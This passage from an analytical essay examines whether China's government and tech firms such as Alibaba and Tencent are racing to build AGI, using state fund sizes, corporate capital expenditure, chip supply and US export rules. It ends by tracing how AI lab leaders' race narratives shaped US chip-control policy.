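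Borrowers also have to repay these loans, so the programme helps them by less than the amount it lends. Suppose the bank lends 200 billion yuan, one year's share, at an interest rate one percentage point below what borrowers would pay elsewhere. They would save 2 billion yuan a year. In the investment rule, S is that 2 billion, and companies must still expect to earn back the other 198 billion. However, a loan that no other bank would have made could help a company much more than the interest it saves.

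Local governments usually offer smaller benefits. Some cities hand out vouchers for computing power, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. The finance ministry has also proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government agencies compare bids. Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, cites reports that subsidies have halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. If electricity is a tenth of a data centre's total cost, halving the bill saves 5%. That could determine which chips a company uses, but probably not whether it tries to build AGI.

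Local officials have also wasted money. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, writes in the same forum that they raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. The Five-Year Plan gives Beijing more control over where new data centres go and continues work on a national network that sends computing jobs to underused sites. This is a kind of centralisation, but it is meant to get more out of chips China already has.

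Many cities and provinces also run investment funds. *一周产业基金* (姚, 2026) describes a 22 billion yuan fund that nine of Beijing's state-owned companies and one of its districts set up in June 2026. It will last 15 years and invest in advanced industry and the reform of state companies. Wuhan's first municipal AI fund has 1 billion yuan for humanoid robots, sensors, chips and similar projects. That amount would buy Nvidia servers with about 420 chips in total.

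State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). Those figures cover every industry and count money that investors have promised to funds. The state's share of a successful AI lab can be far lower. It was about 19% across both of DeepSeek's funding rounds, and much of that came from companies such as China Mobile, which may simply want a good investment or a supplier.

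### Public and private spending compared

If the Big Fund and the national AI fund each spent all their capital in five years, they would together spend about 81 billion yuan a year. The Bank of China programme would bring the yearly total to 281 billion. The five-year assumption is generous, since the Big Fund can take up to 15.

At their rate in the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba and Tencent would together spend about 528 billion yuan a year on capital expenditure. The two state funds would spend 15% as much. Counting all the bank finance as public spending would raise the state total to 281 billion yuan a year, or 53% as much. Including ByteDance's spending would lower both percentages. The 281 billion yuan is about $42 billion, roughly half of what Amazon spent in one quarter.

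Investors also put over 300 billion yuan into China's AI sector in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). Some of that money came from the state, so the total doesn't measure private spending alone. But it shows how quickly AI companies were raising money while the national AI fund had 60 billion yuan to invest over several years.

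If the government adopted the draft plan for a data-centre network and paid for most of it, public spending would no longer be small next to private spending. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 80% of the network's technology would be Chinese. *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) describes the investment as state-backed, which leaves open how much would come from the budget and how much from banks and companies. Spread evenly over the plan's term, the investment would come to 400 billion yuan a year, about three-quarters of Alibaba's and Tencent's combined rate of spending.

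### A state institute that openly wants AGI

The best evidence that the state supports AGI research is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with backing from Beijing's city government and two national ministries. Its stated purpose is to build general agents with the core mental abilities of human beings, so "general artificial intelligence" is not a mistranslation here.

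According to a CSET study of the institute, Zhu has told senior officials that his project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes through which Mao's China built nuclear weapons and launched a satellite. This shows what he wanted officials to believe, since a scientist who depends on the state has a reason to compare his work with an achievement it is proud of.

BIGAI has also chosen to pursue what it calls "small data, big task" research rather than build the very large language models that American labs favour. This research draws on neuroscience and the study of human thinking. If it works, China might reach AGI without an enormous cluster. But most of the recent progress in AI has come from large models, so a government that thought it had only a few years to beat the United States would be taking a great risk by relying on BIGAI.

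### What followed DeepSeek's rise

Liang met China's premier, Li Qiang, on January 20, 2025, when Li invited experts and business people to comment on a draft of the annual work report. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, so R1's success can't have prompted the invitation, although an earlier model had already attracted attention. On February 17, Liang attended a meeting between Xi and private entrepreneurs.

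ChinaTalk's Believer takes these meetings as serious recognition from the state. The Skeptic replies that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the car maker BYD. Huawei designs AI chips, though, so its seat may also reflect official interest in AI. But an invitation doesn't commit the state to funding a company, and official favour may not last. In 2013 Li Keqiang, then premier, praised Jack Ma at similar events, years before the crackdown on Alibaba.

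The work report that Liang discussed was about applications. It repeated the previous year's AI Plus initiative and promised wide use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. It did not include a national AGI project, whether or not Liang had asked for one.

Chinese AI policy became more ambitious after DeepSeek's success. Xi led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, and AI Plus grew from a line in the work report into a ten-year programme with adoption targets. The Five-Year Plan then added a sentence about AGI. DeepSeek's success probably gave officials more confidence in Chinese models, but they still mostly asked for wider use, better chips and more computing power.

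The national AI fund joined DeepSeek's first funding round in 2026, more than a year after Liang met Xi. DeepSeek hadn't sought outside money before then, so the delay doesn't show that the state lacked interest. The size of the fund's investment is better evidence of how interested the state was, and it was about a twentieth of what Liang himself put in.

China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that DeepSeek paused its second funding round in July because Liang was displeased that his remarks had leaked. That he could keep investors waiting for this reason also suggests that he was in charge and wasn't running a government project.

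### Diffusion or AGI by several routes

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, is among those who think China's policy is to spread AI through the economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue this at length in The Wire China. They say that most of China's influential advisers are not convinced AGI is imminent and see today's methods as promising but probably inadequate. It is unclear whether the top leaders consider AGI desirable, and they mainly want AI to make the economy more productive and less dependent on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that American companies are racing one another and use China to argue against regulation.

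ChinaTalk gave its Skeptic the stronger case in early 2025 for similar reasons. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no effort to gather the country's chips in one place. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science policy, had said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. In 2023, Chinese regulators had made Baidu wait months before it could offer its chatbot to the general public. A government rushing to reach AGI would have approved it sooner. But the delay came before DeepSeek, and it may reflect worries about censorship more than a view of AGI.

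The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly argues that the 2026 plan puts practical uses ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Before the plan was adopted, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expected planners to bet heavily on robots and brain–computer interfaces (*China's next five-year bet on AI*).

Jamestown and the Georgetown researchers reply that China need not choose between spreading the use of AI and pursuing AGI. Wider use earns money and political support that can sustain research, and better models make AI more useful. In a response to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan, CSET argues that China is pursuing both at the same time. It says the state backs several routes to AGI, including large models, brain-inspired AI and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical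 world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, so putting robots in factories could serve both industrial policy and AGI research.

This argument weakens the common inference that Chinese officials lack interest in AGI because they fund robots and China has no 100,000-chip cluster. If officials hope to reach AGI through robots, they would fund robots and may not need such a cluster. But a government with no interest in AGI would also fund robots if it had a shrinking workforce and a huge manufacturing industry, so the spending isn't evidence for either view.

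Jamestown sometimes treats calls for better AI as evidence that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. When MIIT told manufacturers in June 2025 to combine general large models with industry-specific ones, Jamestown concluded that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy. It also reads AGI ambitions into Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo, though it concedes that he didn't use the term. If every call for better AI counts as support for AGI, no Chinese AI policy could count as evidence against the claim.

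Jamestown and CSET still have a good case that the Chinese state wants AGI in some form, and both BIGAI and the sentence in the Five-Year Plan support it. They have much weaker evidence that the state considers AGI urgent. Supporting several routes makes sense for a government that doesn't know which will work and expects to have time to find out. The American labs have put most of their money into one route because they think it is already working.

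The preference for Chinese chips also suggests that officials expect a long contest. Nvidia's chips are better, so a government that expected AGI within two or three years should want its labs to have as many of them as possible. Building a network with 80% Chinese technology would slow those labs at first but protect them later if Washington tightened its export controls. That makes sense for a government that cares about China's position in 2035, whether or not it expects AGI by then.

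### Are strong models evidence about the state?

A September 2026 article in The Wire China argued that two new models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, had surprised people who thought Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier. It blamed analysts who had taken Beijing's emphasis on economic uses as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled".

The models refute the claim that Chinese labs neglect the frontier. They are much weaker evidence about the government, because the labs have their own reasons to build good models. Suppose there is a 90% chance of models this good if the state is racing to AGI, and an 80% chance if it only wants AI to be widely adopted and leaves the frontier to private companies. Someone who gave each possibility a 50% chance before seeing the models should then put the chance of a state race at about 53%. These probabilities are invented, but the shift is small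 whenever the labs would be almost as likely to build such models without a state race.

The state is more involved with Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, than with Moonshot. State-led funds have invested in Zhipu, and Sun writes that it adapted its GLM models to Huawei and Cambricon chips partly because public-sector customers in effect require them. The government can therefore influence what a lab builds, but officials used that influence to get models that run on Chinese chips and serve government offices. A state racing to AGI would more likely have pressed for the most capable model Zhipu could train.

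### What would settle it

The way China uses its national computing network could show whether the state is trying to reach AGI first. According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), officials and engineers at the World AI Conference in July 2026 presented a version of the network as a single grid from which people could draw computing power as easily as switching on a light. They expected the work to take decades. If factories, hospitals and small companies get most of the capacity, the network will be a tool for spreading AI through the economy, however large it becomes.

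There would be much stronger evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach AGI first if it reserved the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's best chips for one lab for several months and made paying customers wait. It would do this only if it thought the resulting model was worth more than everything those customers would have used the chips for. ChinaTalk suggested a similar sign in 2025: a sudden concentration of resources along with a change in what leaders say. Satellite images could reveal a data centre of that size but not who was using it, so outsiders would probably have to infer that from chip shortages elsewhere or a sudden jump in one lab's models.

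One sign that China was racing to AGI by another route might be a budget of tens of billions of yuan for BIGAI or a robotics institute, with a deadline for human-level AI. If China has plenty of advanced chips by 2030, but the government still spreads them among ordinary users and gives its AGI institutes no deadline, a chip shortage will no longer explain why it isn't racing.

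## What determines how much Chinese firms spend?

Alibaba and Tencent spend far more on AI than China's state investment funds do, so most of the country's build-out depends on what companies decide. But a company can only spend usefully on chips it can get. When chips are scarce, a leader who expects superintelligence and one who only wants more cloud customers may end up with the same budget, so their budgets are weak evidence of what they believe.

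### Capital expenditure since 2023

| Period | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33bn yuan ($4.6bn) | 24bn yuan ($3.4bn) |
| 2024 | 86bn yuan ($11.8bn) | 77bn yuan ($10.7bn) |
| Q2 2025 | 38.7bn yuan ($5.4bn) | 19.1bn yuan ($2.7bn) |
| Q3 2025 | 31.5bn yuan ($4.4bn) | 13.0bn yuan ($1.8bn) |
| Q2 2026 | 67.8bn yuan ($10.0bn) | 52.8bn yuan ($7.8bn) |
| Q3 2026 | 50.5bn yuan ($7.5bn) | 81.4bn yuan ($12.1bn) |

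Alibaba's first two figures are for financial years that began in April. Baidu spent much less, with capital expenditure of about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in 2023 and 8 billion ($1.1 billion) in 2024. ByteDance doesn't publish its accounts, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it had invested about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) that year and planned 160 billion ($23 billion) for 2026. Tencent spent 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than ByteDance had planned for the whole year, according to Tencent's results on 金融界.

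Tencent's total for the third quarter depends on the measure. The table uses the capital expenditure in its accounts, which rose 527% from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan. The press total of 131.9 billion for the two companies uses the same measure. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent paid 65.1 billion in cash for capital assets. Tencent classes 63.6 billion of those payments as operating, up 257%, according to 金融界.

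None of these measures captures everything Tencent paid for computing. *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (韦, 2026) reports that the company's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan but would have been plus 16.9 billion without its advance payments for computing. Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent paid for capital expenditure. They appear in its operating cash flow rather than its capital expenditure.

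Alibaba and Tencent together spent roughly $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the four big American spenders spent $210 billion, more than ten times as much. Adding a quarter of ByteDance's planned budget to the Chinese total reduces the ratio to about eight.

The spending gap is much smaller relative to revenue. Capital expenditure was 19% of revenue at Alibaba and 39% at Tencent, or 28% for the two together. The four American firms also spent about 28% a year earlier, and Jefferies put the figure for the big American cloud firms at 33% by the second quarter of 2026. Alibaba's percentage looks low partly because much of its revenue comes from retail. Its capital expenditure was 83% of its cloud revenue.

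### Does the more convinced leader spend more?

Something other than leaders' beliefs about superintelligence probably explains most of the recent increase in Tencent's spending. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has presented his company's data centres as preparation for superintelligence, while Pony Ma of Tencent has said that launching a month early matters little. Alibaba spent more than twice as much as Tencent from April to September 2025 (70.2 billion yuan against 32.1 billion), as we would expect if leaders' beliefs set the budgets. But in the same six months of 2026, Tencent spent 134.2 billion yuan, more than four times as much as before, while Alibaba spent 118.2 billion. Tencent's leaders had not started to talk about superintelligence in the meantime.

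Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI-native businesses, and that Tencent could keep using it to train new models and serve users. Tencent's AI agent, WorkBuddy, already had more than 10 million daily users, who together used over 100 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.

Tencent's new AI products don't yet pay for themselves. Its adjusted operating profit was 68.1 billion yuan in the third quarter and would have been 83.3 billion without them, so they reduced it by about 15 billion. Tencent is therefore betting on future revenue, though an ordinary software company might make the same bet without expecting AGI.

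Tencent also seems to be in a hurry. Lau expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. Tencent still expects its spending to stay near its peak through 2027, whereas a company that saw no harm in waiting would put off some purchases until prices fell. Fear of losing users to Alibaba and ByteDance could explain this just as well as a belief about transformative AI. Tencent may also fear that Washington will restrict chips further, which would make it sensible to buy early even at a high price.

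### Customers and cash

Alibaba's budget is easier to explain by demand. Revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew by 53% in the third quarter, to 61 billion yuan, while capital expenditure grew by 60%. Revenue from outside customers grew by 64%, and the division's adjusted profit more than doubled to 8.8 billion yuan, as 饶 reports. Customers also paid in advance for cloud services, which offset some of the cash Alibaba spent on building, according to 金融界. These payments are stronger evidence of demand than a forecast because the customers have already spent the money.

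Higher prices also account for some of Alibaba's increase in spending. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists more expensive chip components among the company's reasons, along with the timing of purchases and the extra processors that AI agents need. If prices had risen by 20%, a 60% larger budget would buy only 33% more equipment, less than the growth in cloud revenue.

Demand explains less of what Alibaba spends on its own models and apps. The division that makes them had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the quarter and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion. Wu's belief in superintelligence may matter more there, because it helps justify years of losses on the Qwen models. But Alibaba also hopes the Qwen app will bring shoppers to its online stores.

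Tencent's cloud revenue grew by 35%, much more slowly than its capital expenditure, however that spending is measured. Demand from outside customers therefore explains less of its spending, although Tencent also needs servers for its own products.

Neither company was close to running out of money. Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the third quarter and minus 44.7 billion in the second. Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) shows that it had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, and it raised another HK$80 billion by selling shares in August. The company expects positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. If its free cash flow averaged minus 40 billion yuan a quarter until then, it would use up 280 billion. The total could be larger, because Alibaba expects to invest most heavily in 2027 and early 2028.

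Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt in September, a small debt for a company that takes in over 200 billion a quarter. Shareholders were still uneasy, and Tencent's and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell sharply on November 19, the day after Tencent reported its results, according to 金融界. Wu warned that evening that Alibaba might build less, but he blamed computing policy rather than investors.

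### What Beijing changes

The Chinese government influences which chips companies buy. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

Beijing was less consistent about the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, began reviewing applications to sell the H200 to China case by case. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials at first said the chip was not permitted, and that the government then approved a first batch, mostly for a few large internet companies. Beijing seems to have rationed foreign chips, letting leading companies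 have some while protecting the market for Chinese chips.

The government can lower companies' spending by steering them away from Nvidia chips. Suppose a company wants to buy 50 billion yuan of chips, but the government blocks 20 billion yuan of its Nvidia orders and Chinese chip makers can supply only 10 billion yuan more. The company then spends 40 billion yuan. The policy may raise spending later, because Chinese chip makers with a guaranteed market can afford to expand.

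Companies also have their own reasons to switch to Chinese chips. Alibaba expects better profit margins from chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head than from chips it buys elsewhere. Its finance chief, Xu Hong, said the company had always based its plans for 2030 on T-Head's supply chain. Tencent's managers expect every Chinese company to depend on domestic chips in the long run, and think the latest American restrictions will speed this up. American controls and Chinese industrial policy push companies in the same direction, so one can't tell from a company's purchase of Chinese chips which government caused it.

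### Three ways to get chips

Chinese companies can import advanced chips, use them in data centres abroad or buy Chinese ones. Each route has its own limit.

**Imports.** The January 2026 US export rule limits the computing power of the chips an exporter sends to China to half that of the chips it ships to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It also requires a laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant to list any remote users from China, according to BIS. These conditions apply in addition to any limits Beijing sets on imports.

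**Data centres abroad.** A Chinese company can train a model on servers in Malaysia without bringing a chip into China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. Some may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without the required licences. BIS (2026) said in guidance of May 31 that exporters needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was.

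**Domestic production.** In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Alibaba's own supply depends on T-Head, whose current chip, the Zhenwu M890, is in commercial use. Its successor, the V900, has three times the computing power and should enter mass production in early 2027. Alibaba expects to spend most heavily as production of these chips grows, which is consistent with supply limiting its spending.

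Tencent's spending also points to chip supply. Its quarterly capital expenditure fell from 36.6 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 13 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then rose to 81.4 billion a year later. Its revenue grew throughout, and its leaders' beliefs about AI are unlikely to have changed enough within two years to explain such large swings. In November 2025 they said that the limited availability of AI chips was holding spending below their earlier plan.

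But supply may not explain the whole fall. In August 2025 Lau had said that Tencent had enough chips to train its models, so the company may also have been using up chips it had bought earlier. The 527% rise that followed started from a low base, which exaggerates the growth. Over the first nine months of the year, Tencent's capital expenditure rose by 179%.

### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Wu warned that changing computing policies might lower Alibaba's building targets and overall investment plan. The target at risk was the 20 gigawatts of data centres planned for 2032. Wu also told analysts that new export controls on computing would affect the next year's products. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) identifies these controls as an American rule on remote access to chips that took effect the same day.

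BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out what the rule restricts:

- A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- The owner or operator of a data centre needs a licence if it starts serving such companies on that scale after the chips have arrived.
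- Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, whoever uses them, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary.

The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in shops and on social media. A company like ByteDance could therefore keep using foreign servers to recommend videos, but would need a licensed supplier to train a large language model on those servers.

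The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). About 760 H100s reach the threshold, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the chips among several sites, because data centres that work together as one system count as one.

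BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also doesn't stop Alibaba from using Chinese chips or American ones it already has in China. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, which suggests that it won't readily approve large training clusters.

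Alibaba expected its cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% in its next financial year, while analysts had expected more than 50%. Its third-quarter cloud revenue was equivalent to 244 billion yuan a year, so growth of 30% instead of 50% would mean about 49 billion yuan less revenue. Alibaba expects growth to return to more than 50% in 2028, once it has more of its own chips.

Alibaba showed little sign of weak demand, which might also have led an executive to blame Washington. Growth in its cloud revenue from outside customers had just accelerated from 45% to 64%. Tencent, which had no reason to excuse Alibaba, also described a shortage. Lau said that advanced computing power was scarcer overseas, whether Tencent rented it or built it, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release as a result.

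The two companies disagreed about the effect on sales. Tencent expected little harm to its cloud revenue because its cloud mostly runs finished models for users (inference), and efficient models can run well on Chinese chips. Alibaba's cloud also serves AI labs that train models, which may explain why it expected more harm. Both companies expected more trouble with training than with inference, so the rule may slow the development of the best Chinese models more than it slows the spread of AI through China's economy.

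### What belief can do when chips are scarce

In the investment rule, the probability a leader assigns to transformative AI, p, matters only if extra spending improves the firm's chance of being at the frontier. Suppose a company has 100 billion yuan but can get only 60 billion yuan of useful chips and the buildings to house them. The other 40 billion would buy empty halls, which bring in no revenue and train no models. A leader who is certain that AGI will arrive next year should stop at 60 billion, and so should a leader who puts the chance at 5% but has enough customers to fill the servers. An outsider could not tell from their budgets which leader was certain of AGI.

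Scarcity can also raise the price of chips without cutting off supply. If the equipment in the earlier starting case cost $200 billion instead of $100 billion, the shortfall would rise from $40 billion to $140 billion and the break-even p from 10% to 35%. A leader whose p is 30% would build at the normal price but not at the doubled one. Chinese companies have faced much larger markups on some Nvidia servers, so a Chinese leader could share an American leader's beliefs and still buy far fewer chips.

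A leader who believes in transformative AI can still try to loosen the limit on chips by designing them, training models that need fewer of them or signing contracts years ahead. Alibaba has worked on its chip unit, T-Head, for years, and Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports the company saying that its next Qwen model is training on T-Head's chips. A manager told analysts that any delay from the American rule should be short, because T-Head's chips would be able to support very large training runs in the first quarter of 2027.

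That effort is weak evidence of conviction, because Alibaba also rents the chips to cloud customers, and owning the design should raise its profits. Reserving scarce chips for training while customers wait to rent them would be stronger evidence. Tencent did the opposite in the third quarter, giving more of its computing power to outside customers, which it said partly explained its faster cloud growth.

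Wu's warning shows that a leader's belief does little to offset a shortage. Two months after his September speech on superintelligence, he was considering a smaller spending target because of a U.S. rule, although nothing suggested that he had changed his mind or lost customers.

### Does scattered computing show a lack of belief?

ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued that China was held back by a lack of belief in transformative AI rather than a lack of chips. The Skeptic's evidence was that China added at least a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them instead of gathering them into clusters as large as the American ones.

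Many of the million AI chips China bought in 2024 were Nvidia H20s, a model that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export controls. An H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, roughly 15% of an H100's. If all million had been H20s, their combined processing power would have equalled that of about 150,000 H100s. That is enough in principle to match one leading American cluster, but only if a single lab had obtained most of the chips in the country.

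No lab leader could have redirected the chips in a provincial data centre, because they belonged to whoever had built it, often a local government or a telecoms company trying to meet an official target. If those chips sat idle, the owners planned poorly and officials perhaps had little interest in AGI. The idle chips aren't evidence of what Liang Wenfeng believed at DeepSeek, since he had no control over them. Nor could he easily have rented them all to train a large model, because training requires chips that work well together and exchange data very quickly, which is hard to achieve with a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips spread across ten cities.

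A company that mostly wanted to run chatbots for customers could also spread its chips across small clusters without wasting them. Inference doesn't need 100,000 chips in one place, and the H20's fast memory made it better at inference than you would expect from its processing power.

Tencent's reaction to the November rule is further evidence against the Skeptic. If scattered chips in China could have replaced a large cluster abroad, losing access to foreign computing power should not have delayed Tencent's next model. Lau's warning suggests that even one of China's richest companies was short of good chips in usable clusters.

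The Skeptic is more convincing about 2023. Until October of that year, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, which had nearly the full processing power of Nvidia's best chips but slower chip-to-chip connections. ChatGPT had already shown that people wanted AI. Yet Alibaba and Tencent's total capital expenditure was only about $8 billion combined, and Alibaba spent slightly less than it had the year before. The big American companies spent $150 billion, though that was hardly more than they had spent in 2022.

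The leaders of Chinese firms could have bought many more good chips in 2023 but chose not to, perhaps because they doubted AGI, doubted that customers would pay, or were still cautious after the government's crackdown on technology companies. The two companies nearly tripled their spending in 2024, but by then the best chips were illegal to import. A lack of conviction or demand therefore helps explain why China started late, but chip supply better explains why its companies were not spending more in 2026.

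## How have lab leaders' beliefs entered national policy?

The American rule that led Eddie Wu to warn of a smaller build-out at Alibaba took effect in November 2026. Six months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called for tighter chip controls. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, one of the company's complaints was that Chinese labs used American chips in foreign data centres. The new rule restricts that practice, as Anthropic wanted. But Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under President Biden, also wanted to close that loophole, as he explained in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Anthropic may have persuaded officials, or they may already have agreed with it.

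Similar views among lab leaders and officials are therefore weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be an adviser bringing a lab leader's idea into government, or an official changing a policy after hearing a lab leader's argument.

### The main study

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the claim that America is in a race with China. Liu presented much of the study in *Transformer*, which Hashim edits. Her evidence includes executives' testimony to Congress, advertisements, submissions to the White House, government contracts, political donations, officials' careers and interviews with China specialists.

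Liu describes two groups that drew opposite policy conclusions from the same claim. Under Biden, Eric Schmidt, several think tanks and Anthropic wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, a group around the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Peter Thiel has favoured light regulation and the export of American technology. This kind of research can show who knew whom and who stood to gain, but not what the government would have done if the companies had kept quiet.

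Liu discloses that the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is Transformer's main funder and also funds the centre where she is a resident journalist. The foundation has funded two of the think tanks she discusses, CSET and RAND. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu criticises organisations that the foundation has supported, so the funding doesn't seem to have determined her conclusions. But a foundation concerned about global catastrophes may welcome her call for the United States and China to cooperate.

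Much of the case against the race narrative comes from one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh. He co-wrote *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), which sets out the narrative's dangers, and The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length, so these works are less independent of one another than they may appear.

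### From a sales pitch to a national commission

Fear of losing an AI race took hold in the United States in 2017, after China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman began telling American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Landymore's account of the New Yorker's reporting, says that when they asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. Altman had asked the government for billions of dollars, but OpenAI turned to Microsoft for funding two years later. He clearly tried to influence the government, but there is little sign that he succeeded.

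Altman's colleagues also considered profiting from rivalry between countries. In 2017 Greg Brockman discussed what staff called the "countries plan", under which governments such as China's and Russia's might have bid against each other for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country has to fund OpenAI and refusing becomes "kind of dangerous". Landymore reports that OpenAI dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit.

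Technology companies also cited competition with China in disputes unrelated to AGI. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Executives can make this argument about any technology that China also develops, whether or not they believe in AGI.

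Executives had a more formal role on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission, which included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud division.

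The commission's 2021 report said the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. It recommended spending five times as much on AI at the Pentagon, working more closely with commercial AI suppliers and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. Some of the commissioners' employers could expect to sell more to the government as a result. Horvitz and Andrew Moore of Google abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

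The industry clearly influenced the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, because its executives helped write it. But their case did not depend on AGI arriving soon. The report explicitly rejects the comparison with the space race, on the grounds that AI is not a single technological breakthrough. The commissioners also opposed a complete break with China and thought America could compete without "severing all technology commerce", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

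### Who designed the chip controls

Researchers who moved into government shaped the October 2022 chip controls more visibly than any lab leader did. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the idea to work at the national commission and CSET. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, said his group realised that America controlled a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging America and its allies to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. All four men had joined the Biden administration by 2021, as had Jason Matheny, CSET's first director and a member of the commission.

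Biden's incoming team had instructions to work on controls before he took office. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra then played a key role in designing the policy and united the departments in support of it. The influence is documented here, since the same people proposed the idea and later helped carry it out.

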